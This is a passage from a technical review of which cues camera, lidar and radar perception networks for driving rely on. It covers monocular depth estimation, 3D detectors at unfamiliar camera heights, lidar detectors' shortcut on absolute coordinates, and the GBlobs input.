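With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a pedestrian whose feet are 50 pixels below the horizon is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 metres away. If the pedestrian is 1.8 metres tall and appears 60 pixels tall, the second formula gives 1,000 × 1.8 / 60, which is also 30 metres.

The position formula works for any object that stands on the road, but it requires the camera's height and the row of the horizon. The size formula instead requires the object's true height. The table shows what happens when one assumption fails but the pedestrian stays at 30 metres and the software keeps using the original camera height, horizon row and body height.

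| What has changed | Distance from position (m) | Distance from size (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Camera pitched down by 1° | 46 | 30 |
| Camera 0.76 m higher | 20 | 30 |
| Pedestrian on a platform 0.5 m above the road | 45 | 30 |
| Pedestrian is a child 1.2 m tall | 30 | 45 |

Braking can dip the nose of a car, which moves the whole scene up in the image. One degree of pitch shifts the scene by about 17 pixels here, which leaves the pedestrian's feet only 33 pixels below the old horizon row and raises the estimate to 46 metres. The error grows with distance. For a pedestrian 10 metres away, the same pitch gives an estimate of 11.3 metres. A higher camera shrinks every estimate by the same factor, 1.5 / 2.26. Measuring y from the actual horizon in each image would remove nearly all of the pitch error but none of the height error.

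### Pasted cars in KITTI

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested which of these cues four published CNNs used: MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. One was trained on stereo pairs, two on video and one partly on measured distances. The test images came from KITTI, a public dataset recorded with cameras and a lidar on a car.

Van Dijk and de Croon cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into free lanes in other KITTI images. They then simulated moving each object to as much as three times its original distance. In the control images, position and apparent size both changed as they would on a real road. For example, at three times the distance, a car whose wheels were originally 90 pixels below the horizon appeared with its wheels 30 pixels below it and at a third of its original size. In a second set of images, the objects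 moved up but kept their size, and in a third, they shrank but stayed in the same position.

When both image position and apparent size changed, the estimates from three of the networks matched the simulated distance well, while LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only position changed, the estimates from all four roughly followed the distance, with some overestimation or underestimation. When only size changed, none of the networks estimated any change in distance.

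The last two sets put the cues in conflict, so they measure cue preference, and all four networks relied more on position than on size. MonoDepth's estimates varied more when the car moved without shrinking than when both cues changed, which suggests that a car of the wrong size still affected its estimates.

### Pitch and roll

A network that uses vertical position to estimate distance may find the horizon in each image or rely on a fixed row. Van Dijk and de Croon compared the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth maps with the true horizon from the lidar data. The implied horizon moved only 6 pixels for every 10 that the true horizon moved. Errors in the lidar reference could explain part of this gap, since the horizon in ordinary KITTI images varies by only about 10 pixels either way.

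Van Dijk and de Croon cropped each image at different heights, shifting the horizon by up to 30 pixels, which corresponds to a pitch of two or three degrees. All four networks underestimated the shift. An earlier version of the paper, which tested only MonoDepth, gives a slope of 0.71 for the estimated shift against the true shift. The cropping also changed the estimated distances to obstacles, although each obstacle was still the same number of pixels below the horizon.

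In the worked example, a network that corrected obstacle distances for 71% of a one-degree pitch would place the pedestrian at about 33 metres, instead of 46 without the correction. This is a considerable improvement, but a braking vehicle would still encounter the remaining error every day. When crops were tilted by up to ten degrees to test roll, all four networks also detected the tilt but underestimated it.

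### Ground contact and shadow

A network that needs only the point where an object meets the road should be able to estimate the distance to objects it has never seen. MonoDepth did so for some unfamiliar shapes, including triangles, and seemed to base their distance on their lowest point. But when van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed mostly flat road where the objects were.

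To find out what was missing, they altered the appearance of whole KITTI images. MonoDepth's average error was 12.4% of the true distance on ordinary images, 13.0% on grey ones and 12.8% on ones with false colours. Replacing every object with the average colour of its class raised the error to 24.4%. But flat colours remove brightness differences and shadows as well as texture, so we can't tell from this result alone which cue was missing.

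Van Dijk and de Croon next removed parts of a car. MonoDepth still detected the car without its interior, but without the bottom edge it detected the sides as two separate thin objects. The researchers then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not, despite having similar contrast with the road.

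Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath. When the experimenters painted shadows under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both objects, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

These experiments don't settle why the networks learned this. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the training images varied too little, or that CNNs handle changes in position more readily than changes in scale.

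### Which pixels a depth network needs

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, approached the same question by looking for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's depth map. Hoyer and colleagues used a similar trade-off between keeping few pixels and preserving the output to find the context a segmentation network needs, but Hu and colleagues trained a second network to produce the mask for each image. On indoor images, one depth network's error was 37% higher with 36% of the pixels than with the full image.

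On KITTI, the masks kept some edges and dropped others that were just as strong. In one image, they kept a guard rail but dropped the white line on the road. The masks also kept the insides of small objects and almost always kept the region around the vanishing point, where parallel road edges appear to meet.

Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise objects and use their size to judge distance. The results with pasted cars are evidence against this as a general explanation, though the two studies tested different networks. A mask shows which pixels are useful but can't isolate the cue the network uses, because a car's pixels show its size, its position and its contact with the road. *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) raises the same objection to such tools in general, which highlight influential regions without explaining how particular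 cues contribute.

A network's focus on the vanishing point is also ambiguous. The vanishing point could help the network find the horizon, which would fit the partial correction for pitch. But training also penalised errors in metres, which are largest far away, and Hu and colleagues note that this alone could make a network focus on distant regions.

### A transformer on the same test

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the KITTI experiments on DPT, a transformer-based depth network. Ground contact was still an important cue, but DPT depended on it less than MonoDepth did. Object size now contributed to the estimate, although size alone was still not enough. DPT also followed changes in pitch more closely and detected the fridge without a painted shadow.

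DPT was trained on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras before fine-tuning on KITTI. When the camera changes from image to image, a model can't rely on a fixed horizon row to predict distance, so the varied data may explain the improvement as well as the architecture does. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and architecture.

### Encoding a cue and using it

Large vision models learn general-purpose features from huge image collections, and many depth networks now build on them. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 such models on six tasks, each based on a cue that people use to judge depth.

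| Cue | Task |
|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon line |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | Find the vanishing point |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in 3D |
| Texture gradient | Decide which of two patches on a textured plane is closer |

For each task, a small network, called a probe, was trained to produce the answer from the model's features while the model itself was kept fixed. Depth Anything V2, which specialises in depth, had the best average score. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, which were trained without depth labels, were among the top five, and CLIP came last. No model did well on all six tasks. Models that scored well also tended to support more accurate depth estimates.

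A successful probe shows that the features contain the answer to its task, but not that a depth network built on those features uses that information. In the size task, a probe might also learn that vans are bigger than bicycles without relating apparent height to distance, as the size formula does. Likewise, finding the horizon is only the first step in judging distance from an object's position below it. Danier and colleagues say only that models may use these cues.

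The researchers also trained models on the six tasks to see whether depth estimation improved. For DINOv2, the share of indoor pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 87.8% to 87.1% after this training. The share rose to 88.5% when the probe received the old and new features together, while adding random noise in place of the new features gave no gain. This is modest evidence that the cues help, especially since some images in the size task came from the same indoor collection as the depth test.

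Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, directly measured the gap between what models encode and what they use. They tested eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, by asking which of two objects was closer. In some rendered scenes, the farther object was lower in the image or looked larger, so the usual cue pointed to the wrong answer.

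One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered correctly in 94.4% of scenes where the cues agreed with the true depth, but in only 42.8% where vertical position was misleading. In those misleading scenes, its answers often followed position, but a probe on its features for the two objects recovered the correct order 99.0% of the time. Zou and Marttinen fitted the probe on scenes where neither cue predicted depth, so it couldn't have succeeded simply by using position or size.

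Strengthening the depth signal inside the model, without changing its weights, raised accuracy on the misleading scenes from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same operation helped some other models much less. On real photographs where vertical position was misleading, it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B from 52.8% to 47.2%.

Vertical position misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. In the photographs Zou and Marttinen used, the lower object was closer in 76% of pairs with a clear difference in position, while the larger object was closer in 58% of pairs with a clear difference in size. Position would therefore be the more reliable cue for a model trained on similar pictures. However, the images were indoor photographs and rendered scenes, and choosing the closer object is a different task from estimating a distance in metres.

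### Detectors at unseen camera heights

Camera height hardly changes within a dataset recorded from one car, but a manufacturer may want to use the same network in a delivery robot or a truck. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how a change in camera height affects detectors that predict 3D boxes from a single image. They trained the detectors on 25,000 images from the CARLA simulator at car height, then tested them in another simulated town with the camera up to 0.70 metres lower or 0.76 metres higher.

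The table gives AP in per cent for GUP Net, a CNN-based detector. A predicted box counts as correct only if its 3D IoU with the true box is at least 0.7.

| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Car height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at car height | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| The same, with true depth substituted | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| CHARM3R, trained at car height | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Trained at the height of the test | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

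Replacing the predicted depth with the true depth helped more than correcting any other single part of the box, so depth was the largest source of error. The unusual views were not too difficult, because detectors trained at those heights did better than the one trained at car height (bottom row). A higher camera sees past more obstructions, but Kumar and colleagues have no explanation for the good result at the lower height.

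The direction of the error is consistent with reliance on vertical position. Kumar and colleagues assume that a detector's depth estimate decreases linearly as an object's centre moves down the image. Raising the camera by ΔH moves the centre down by f ΔH / Z pixels, so the detector should judge the object to be closer. GUP Net's mean depth error was −0.63 metres at the higher camera position and +0.53 metres at the lower one.

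A detector that relied only on the position formula would make much larger errors than these. If the camera normally sat at 1.5 metres, the formula would place a car 20 metres away at about 13 metres after the camera moved up. GUP Net must therefore have taken most of its distance information from something else, and apparent size is an obvious candidate. AP fell so steeply partly because the matching rule is strict. Moving an otherwise perfect box for a four-metre car by 0.63 metres along its length lowers the IoU to 0.73. With a required IoU of 0.5, AP fell less, from 76% to about 41% at both heights.

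CHARM3R calculates a second distance estimate from the position formula, using the known camera height and a predicted point of ground contact, and averages it with the first. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a detector using only the second estimate made errors of −0.80 metres at the lower camera height and +0.55 metres at the higher. These errors were in the opposite direction to those of the first estimate, so averaging brought the mean error close to zero.

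Their mathematical explanation for the ground-based error is less convincing. With the correct new height and the correct contact point, the estimate is

(h + ΔH) / (h / Z + ΔH / Z) = Z,

which has no error at all. Kumar and colleagues get an error by dropping ΔH / Z from the denominator as small, but it is as large relative to h / Z as ΔH is relative to h. For the pedestrian at 30 metres and a camera 0.76 metres higher, the full expression gives 30 metres and the shortened one 45. The measured errors more likely arose because the network misplaced the contact point in unfamiliar views.

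CHARM3R, which averages opposite errors, still performed far below detectors trained at the test height. Giving the network a description of each pixel's viewing ray hardly helped either, with an AP of 8.4% at the lower height and 10.1% at the higher. This is unsurprising because all the training images came from one height, so the network had no examples of how height affects distance.

### Current depth models

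Newer depth models train on many cameras and scenes, and some accept the focal length as an input. Jiang and colleagues compared 11 of them on 4,406 images from seven datasets. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even in the best of their 18 evaluations, the failure rate averaged 7.7% across the datasets.

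In 79% of failures, the relative layout of the scene was right but the scale was wrong, so a single correction factor would have fixed the distances. Jiang and colleagues also found that supplying the true focal length mainly improved scale, though many failures remained. KITTI was comparatively easy. When given the focal length, the recent model MoGe-3 failed on only 0.3% of KITTI images, compared with 5.5% for ETH3D, another dataset with almost the same average score.

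In one indoor dataset, a robot arm filmed the same tables with and without objects. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. This is consistent with the models using familiar sizes, but the objects also added texture and geometry. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patterns creating a false impression of depth consistently mislead current single-image models. This also shows that the models depend on pictorial cues, but it does not isolate the effect of vertical position.

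Neither study varies an object's position and size separately, as the experiment with pasted cars did. The old dependence on position is still clear in the vision-language models and weaker in DPT, and the errors of the 3D detectors are consistent with it. Whether the newest metric depth models share it is still unknown.

### Sound geometry with a limited range

Vertical position is a better cue to distance than a pavement is to the presence of a pedestrian. People only tend to stand on pavements, whereas on flat ground the base of a nearer object must appear lower in the image. If the camera height and horizon are right, the position formula also gives the correct distance to a fallen tree or a fridge, which a network using familiar sizes might misjudge. A network trained to ignore position would lose this advantage.

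A network can misjudge distance if it learns to treat the camera height or the horizon's row in the image as fixed. A fixed camera height is harmless as long as the network is used in only one model of car, but it becomes a shortcut if the maker also intends the network to work in a van whose camera sits higher. A fixed horizon row is harder to justify, because braking, speed bumps and heavy loads all change the pitch of an ordinary car. Hills are another problem, because the road ahead may not lie in the same plane as the road under the wheels.

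Engineers can supply the camera's measured pitch and height, but the viewing-ray experiment suggests that they also need to vary both in training. Shifted crops can easily imitate small changes in pitch. Changes in height are harder to imitate because raising the camera moves near objects farther in the image than distant ones, so no single shift can reproduce the effect.

MonoDepth's dependence on a dark lower edge is a clearer shortcut than its use of image position. The position formula uses the point where an object meets the road, whatever its brightness, so it also applies to a pale box.

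## What lidar detectors rely on

A lidar measures distance directly, so a detector that works on point clouds does not have to infer distance from an object's position in the image, as a camera network does. The relative coordinates of neighbouring points describe an object's shape. Each point's coordinates also give its location in the scene, and a detector can learn from that location.

Texture is harder to find in a point cloud. Even on a car ten metres away, neighbouring points are a few centimetres apart, too far apart to record the weave of a coat or the grain of asphalt. The closest counterparts to texture are intensity, density and scan pattern. Intensity varies over a surface, for example between car paint and a licence plate. Density is how closely the points are spaced, and the scan pattern is their arrangement in rows, one for each laser beam. Density and scan pattern look like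 texture in a plotted point cloud, but they depend largely on the sensor and the distance, so the same coat looks different in another lidar's point cloud.

### Attribution by removing points

*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that scores every lidar point by its contribution to one detection, producing an attribution map. The method requires only the detector's output, so it works with any detector design.

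The method divides space into cubes 20 centimetres wide, deletes the points in a random selection of cubes and runs the detector on the rest. It does this 3,000 times, rotating and shifting the grid of cubes each time. After each run, it compares the original detection with those in the thinned cloud. The similarity S is zero if no box of the same class overlaps the original. Otherwise, it is the new confidence multiplied by scores for how well the two boxes agree in position, size and heading. The contribution of point j is its average similarity over the runs that kept it:

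ψ_j = Σ_i S_i ω_ij / Σ_i ω_ij,

where ω_ij is 1 if run i kept the point and 0 if not. Suppose a point on a car's roof survives two of four runs, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and a point on the door survives the other two, with 0.3 and 0.1. The roof point scores 0.7 and the door point 0.2.

On KITTI, the important parts of a car were its licence plates, its roof and the pillars beside its windows, while the doors mattered little. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most in every detector tested. The maps also suggested reasons for mistakes. PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, mistook a trailer for a car, apparently because of the trailer's licence plate. It also mistook a dumpster for a car, and the map highlighted a top edge that resembled a roof rail.

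Some of the evidence the detectors used lay outside the object. When Schinagl and colleagues deleted every point in a detected box, the detector's confidence did not fall to zero. PointPillars also detected cars in boxes that had never contained any points, and the maps linked these detections to gaps in the points on the ground. A car blocks the laser beams and leaves such a gap behind it, so the gap serves as context, like the dark shadow that the depth network MonoDepth needed under a car. The gap may help with detecting a car that returns few pulses, but anything else that leaves a similar gap could cause a false detection.

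An attribution map shows which points matter but not which of their properties matter. Deleting a point on a licence plate removes its intensity, its position and its contribution to the local shape all at once. The method also deletes about 85% of the cubes at a distance of 25 metres, which leaves the detector with much sparser data than it was trained on. The map may partly reflect how the detector responds to that sparsity.

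### Intensity

Schinagl and colleagues retrained PointPillars without intensity to test whether the licence plates mattered because they reflect strongly. The retrained network relied more on the edges of the car, as did SECOND, a detector that had relied less on the plates from the start. PointPillars therefore probably relied on the plates because of their intensity. The experiment does not show how much accuracy the original network would have lost without intensity, because the network could learn other cues during retraining.

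Two lidars can return different intensities from the same plate, so a rule based on intensity may fail when the sensor changes. *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which intensity harmed performance on unfamiliar datasets, and it leaves intensity out, as does most research on such transfer. Its results therefore concern only geometry. A detector in a production vehicle that uses intensity could have a further weakness that these experiments would not reveal.

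In *GeoPillars*, Dumbre, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much detectors rely on intensity, but a data collection error had given every point the same intensity value. They trained seven detectors on scans from the CARLA simulator, two of them without intensity, and discovered the error later. Removing the constant input still lowered AP by 0.13 points in one design and 0.57 in another, which they attribute to variation between training runs. Without repeated runs, a half-point drop after removing a real cue would be equally hard to interpret.

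The best of the seven detectors reached an AP of 81% for simulated cars without any intensity information. However, 95% of the validation frames were within half a second of a training frame, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on new streets.

### Density and scan pattern

Two neighbouring lidar beams separated by an angle α land about r × tan α apart on a facing surface at distance r, so the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. In the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of drives in the United States, the main lidar's beams are about 0.18° apart vertically and 0.22° apart horizontally. One square metre facing the sensor would receive about 830 points at 10 metres and 33 at 50 metres. *Improving LiDAR 3D Object Detection via Range-based Point Cloud Density Optimization* (Corral-Soto, Grandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports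 about 2,000 to 5,000 points on cars less than 10 metres away, but only 30 to 100 on cars 40 to 50 metres away.

Point density can be a sensible cue. The detector in *Point Density-Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (Hu, Kuai and Waslander, 2022) uses the number of points in a predicted box, together with the box's position, to help set its confidence. Three thousand points, for example, would be far too many for a car 45 metres away. But the expected number depends on the lidar. A Waymo scan contains about 160,000 points and a nuScenes scan about 25,000, so a detector that learned the relation between position and point count from one dataset could assign low confidence to correct boxes in the other.

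Corral-Soto and colleagues also tested how the density of lidar points in the training data affects a detector. When they randomly deleted half of the points within 10 metres, the CenterPoint detector improved at longer distances. They conclude that detectors normally learn too much from dense, nearby objects. They then adjusted the density separately for five distance ranges, using a method that thins the points but preserves the scan pattern. Averaged over four detectors, mAP rose by 1.57 points on ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, and by 0.96 points on Waymo.

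These gains are small, and they do not show how a trained detector performs at an unfamiliar point density, because the researchers thinned the test data as well. Random deletion generally helped less than the method that preserved the scan pattern. This may mean that the pattern matters, but the two methods probably also removed different numbers of points. A cleaner test would compare deleting every second row of a scan with randomly deleting the same number of points.

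### The geometric shortcut

Researchers have recently studied density and intensity less than point coordinates. Most lidar detectors receive global coordinates, which give each point's position relative to a fixed origin on or below the vehicle. Malić and colleagues argue that these detectors learn where objects usually are instead of what they look like, and in a later report they call this the geometric shortcut. In a toy example by Geirhos and colleagues, a network similarly told stars from moons by their location.

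A lidar detector could use height as a shortcut. If most car roofs in a city are about 1.5 metres above the road, a flat patch of points at that height is probably a car. This rule depends on where height is measured from. Waymo places zero at the road surface, whereas KITTI and nuScenes place it at the sensor. With a sensor 1.7 metres above the road, the same roof would be at 1.5 metres in Waymo's coordinates and at −0.2 metres in those of KITTI or nuScenes. Researchers therefore usually shift one dataset by hand until the heights agree.

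Malić and colleagues trained the detector SECOND on KITTI, which consists mostly of small and medium-sized European cars, and applied it to Waymo. It detected an aerial work platform with high confidence, although the training data contained nothing like one. Waymo labels such machines as vehicles, so a benchmark could count the detection as correct even if the detector relied on the wrong cue. Malić and colleagues suspect that it reacted to certain points at certain heights. A version without global coordinates did not detect the platform.

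### How GBlobs removes absolute position

Malić and colleagues' alternative describes the points by their local arrangement. Many detectors divide space into voxels, small boxes that in their main experiments measure 10 by 10 by 15 centimetres. The points in each voxel become a "Gaussian blob", or GBlob, which has a mean μ and a covariance matrix C. For N points p_1 to p_N,

μ = (1/N) Σ_i p_i

C = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − μ)(p_i − μ)ᵀ

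The covariance measures how far the points spread in each direction. Suppose four points on the side of a car are all 12.05 metres ahead of the sensor. They lie 2 centimetres to the left or right of their mean and 4 centimetres above or below it, in all four combinations. The variance is 0 cm² forwards, 4 cm² sideways and 16 cm² vertically, and the other entries of C are zero. This describes a flat, upright patch that is taller than it is wide. If the same four points were ten metres farther away, the mean would change but the covariance would not.

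The mean still contains the absolute position, so Malić and colleagues replace it with an offset d, measured from a local reference point. Their printed formula subtracts the mean from itself, which always gives zero. They presumably intended a reference such as the centre of the voxel, which some earlier detectors use. If that centre were 12.03 metres ahead of the sensor and matched the mean in the other two directions, d would be 2 centimetres forwards and zero in those two directions. The detector receives the three numbers in d and the nine in C instead of global coordinates.

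With this change, identical patches of surface look the same to the network wherever they are, but some information about position remains. The detector still arranges the voxels in a grid, which it needs to place its boxes, and convolutional networks can encode position implicitly. Distant objects also still have fewer points, so density remains a clue to distance.

### Transfer between datasets

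Malić and colleagues trained a standard detector, Voxel R-CNN, with both kinds of input and otherwise left its settings unchanged. The table gives 3D mAP in per cent for cars, pedestrians and cyclists on datasets not used for training. The middle column shows results for the best earlier method designed to transfer to new datasets.

| Trained on → tested on | Global coordinates | Best earlier method | GBlobs |
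|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 46.8 | 46.7 | 67.8 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 21.1 | 25.2 | 37.6 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 9.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 |

The gains over earlier methods exceed 21 points from Waymo to KITTI and 12 points from nuScenes to KITTI, but there is almost no gain from Waymo to nuScenes. Malić and colleagues attribute the last result to sparsity. In nuScenes, 94% of the occupied voxels contain only one or two points, and GBlobs needs at least three to describe a spread. With fewer points, it sets the covariance to zero, so a detector trained on dense Waymo scans loses most of the information it learned to use.

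Training on several datasets gave similar results. When Malić and colleagues trained CenterPoint with GBlobs on three of four datasets and tested it on the remaining one, it beat an earlier method by about 17 points on Waymo, 12 on KITTI and 5 on ONCE. But on nuScenes it scored 8.2%, below the earlier method's 11.0%. They did not train CenterPoint on the same combinations with global coordinates, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the input.

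Malić and colleagues also randomly removed points from KITTI scans to test the inputs on sparse data. With 90% of the points removed, SECOND trained on full KITTI scans still scored over 10 points higher with GBlobs than with global coordinates. But when the detector had been trained on nuScenes and the KITTI scans became much sparser than its training data, global coordinates worked better. They expect lidars as sparse as the one in nuScenes to become obsolete, but even a better lidar's data will become sparse at some distance.

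### Whether position had been the shortcut

GBlobs removes absolute position but also adds a description of local shape. Either change could have improved transfer, so the improvement alone does not prove that the old detector relied on position. Malić and colleagues separated the two changes by training Voxel R-CNN on nuScenes with different inputs.

| Input | 3D mAP on nuScenes | 3D mAP on KITTI |
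|---|---|---|
| Global coordinates | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| Global coordinates and covariance | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| Local offset | 21.8 | 36.0 |
| Covariance | 21.1 | 37.6 |
| Local offset and covariance | 21.9 | 37.6 |

Adding the covariance to global coordinates raised the score on KITTI by only 1.4 points, while replacing the coordinates with a local offset, without the covariance, raised it by 15. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing global position. The Gaussian description is unlikely to have been essential in this case, since few nuScenes voxels have enough points for a useful covariance. The detector probably recognises shapes mainly from which voxels are occupied. In the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, three other local descriptions also reached between 64% and 66%, close to the 67.8% for GBlobs.

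On nuScenes (left column), global coordinates beat GBlobs by less than one point. Global coordinates fit the definition of a shortcut because they add almost nothing on familiar data but greatly reduce performance elsewhere. A test on nuScenes alone would have made them look like the best choice.

Changing the origin gives more direct evidence because it doesn't change the points' positions relative to each other. When Malić and colleagues omitted the usual height correction between nuScenes and KITTI, the average score of the detector with global coordinates fell from 21.1% to 11.2%. With GBlobs, the score stayed at 37.6%, so the shift did not make the objects themselves harder to recognise.

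These results show that the detector depended on absolute coordinates, but they do not prove that it had learned where objects usually are. It may instead have received coordinates outside its training range, which can cause errors even if position was never its main evidence for a car. If so, adding random height shifts to the training data might be enough to fix the problem. Height is a more likely source of the problem than position on the ground, because standard training already rotates and flips the scans, which varies an object's ground position but not its height.

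Dumbre and colleagues tested a more explicit position cue. Their detector contains a learned map with separate values for each cell of the ground around the vehicle. Setting these values to zero lowered AP on simulated scans by only 0.82 points overall. All seven of their detectors failed to transfer to nuScenes, retaining between 4% and 12% of their CARLA accuracy. The three full-resolution detectors with the map retained slightly more than the one without it, but this comparison was not controlled, and Dumbre and colleagues did not try removing the map on nuScenes. All seven detectors also received global coordinates, so the result does not contradict Malić and colleagues. Intensity cannot explain the failure to transfer, since it was constant in both sets of scans.

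### Vertical errors and the size of cars

The gain from Waymo to KITTI varied widely across classes. The table gives AP in per cent. The bird's-eye-view score compares only the footprints of the boxes, while the 3D score also accounts for their height.

| Input | Cars, from above | Cars, 3D | Pedestrians, 3D | Cyclists, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global coordinates | 66.7 | 19.3 | 64.0 | 57.1 |
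| GBlobs | 87.3 | 78.8 | 66.0 | 58.7 |

Cars account for nearly all of the 21-point gain in mAP, and pedestrian AP rose by only two points. The detector with global coordinates often found the car's footprint but got the vertical position or height of the box wrong. If a box is exactly right except that it sits 0.3 metres too high, its 3D IoU with a car 1.5 metres tall is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, just below the required 0.7. The same error for a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall gives 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.7, which is well above the 0.5 required for pedestrians. The pedestrian gain may therefore be small only because boxes with this error already counted as correct.

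A wrong car size could produce the same pattern. Unlike a photograph, a point cloud shows an object's size in metres, but the far side of a car returns no points, so a detector needs to know typical car sizes. Those sizes differ between countries. Malić and colleagues list this size bias as a known problem of transfer and cite Wang and co-authors' *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) among the works that address it. Suppose a detector trained on large American cars predicts a box of 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.8 metres around a car that measures 4.2 by 1.8 by 1.5. Even if the box is perfectly placed, the IoU is 0.79 from above but only 0.66 in 3D.

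Size alone is unlikely to explain the 19.3%, because the detector with GBlobs was trained on the same American boxes and reached 78.8% on German streets. That detector may have measured the visible parts of each car better, or it may have placed the boxes at the right height. A single AP value can't distinguish these explanations, but reporting the errors in vertical position and box size separately would. A developer who sees only the drop in AP might collect more small cars when the detector needs more varied sensor heights.

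### New sensor positions

Differences between countries and lidar models complicate any comparison of datasets. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a sensor-placement track that avoided these differences by using simulated scans from CARLA and changing the arrangement of the lidars on the vehicle. The training and validation data covered four arrangements, and the test data covered six new ones. The organisers' baseline, a lidar-only version of a detector that can also use cameras, reached an mAP of 60.5% on the test data.

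The winning entry, with 78.4%, used GBlobs. In a second report, *GBlobs*, Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025) explain that the entry combined two detectors, one using GBlobs for objects up to 30 metres away and another using global coordinates for objects farther away. At long range, a neighbourhood often contains a single point, so GBlobs have no spread to describe. At the angular resolution of the Waymo lidar, for example, neighbouring beams are about 11 centimetres apart horizontally at 30 metres, while the winning entry's voxels were 7.5 centimetres wide.

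The 30-metre limit was chosen by comparing the two detectors on objects beyond a minimum distance, which was gradually raised. The GBlobs detector did better until that minimum reached about 28 metres, then fell behind rapidly. The combined system therefore still uses absolute position for distant objects, and its design does not prevent any errors the geometric shortcut causes there.

It is unclear how much of the winning score came from GBlobs. On the validation data, GBlobs alone raised mAP from 87.9% to 89.6%, but those scans used the same four arrangements as the training data. Malić and colleagues expect a larger benefit on new arrangements but give no test score that isolates it. The winning entry also merged ten consecutive scans and trained on the validation data. It ran each detector on altered copies of each scan, pooled the boxes and discarded redundant ones.

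Other teams came close while keeping global coordinates. The third-placed team raised the baseline from 60.5% to 72.9% just by merging consecutive scans, which makes the data denser, and to 74.3% by also mixing the known sensor arrangements in training. The second-placed team reached 76.5% by using similar methods and averaging its predictions over altered copies of each scan. Sparse data therefore seems to have been a larger problem in this challenge than reliance on position.

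The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit of GBlobs. The challenge used the nuScenes matching rule, which considers only positions on the ground and so ignores the height errors that GBlobs seemed to correct for cars in KITTI.

### What carries over from photographs

Rankings of texture and shape based on photographs do not apply to lidar. Lidar detectors find pedestrians by the head and shoulders, but this is not evidence of a bias toward shape over texture, because a point cloud contains so little texture. Findings about colour have no direct equivalent in lidar either, although intensity is the closest measurement to colour.

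Two findings about camera networks also apply broadly to lidar detectors. Lidar detectors use an object's surroundings, as the gaps on the ground show, though the specific associations differ from those in photographs. They can also come to depend on a quantity that was constant during data collection, which was camera height or horizon position for camera networks and is the origin of the coordinates for lidar detectors. In both cases the problem stays hidden until someone moves the sensor or changes the reference.

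The testing methods carry over more fully, and some work better with lidar. Style transfer on photographs mixes texture with pieces of shape, but an experimenter can change a lidar point's intensity without moving it. Giving a dumpster panel the intensity of a licence plate would create a clean conflict between intensity and shape. Adding half a metre to every height in a scan would test reliance on absolute height and would take one line of code.

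Moving a single object is more difficult. A car's points become sparser with distance, so shifting them away from the sensor produces a car with too many points. Rotating them around the sensor preserves their distance and density, and could move the car from the road onto the pavement. The tester would also have to fill the gap the car left on the ground and cut a new one behind it. As a control, the tester could move the car elsewhere on the road in the same way. If the detector finds the car at the new spot on the road but misses it on the pavement, it depends on where cars usually are or on the surface around them. Repeating the test with local instead of global coordinates would help to separate these two explanations.

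## What radar networks and combined sensors rely on

Radar gives a network Doppler velocity, a cue that the cameras and lidars in the earlier experiments did not supply. Many radars also report the radar cross section (RCS), roughly the counterpart of lidar intensity. Both cues help a network recognise road users, and either could become a shortcut.

### From echoes to network inputs

Yao, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving*, give the standard formulas. The radar sends chirps whose frequency rises at a rate S. When an echo returns, its frequency differs by f_b from the signal the radar is sending at that moment. The object's range is

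R = c f_b / (2S),

where c is the speed of light. If the object moves, the phase of its echo shifts by Δφ between one chirp and the next, and the Doppler velocity, also called radial velocity, is

V = λ Δφ / (4π T_c),

where λ is the wavelength and T_c the time between chirps. A similar phase comparison between antennas gives the angle. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. A pedestrian approaching at 1.5 metres per second covers only 0.075 millimetres in 50 microseconds, but this shifts the phase by about 14 degrees, which a radar can measure.

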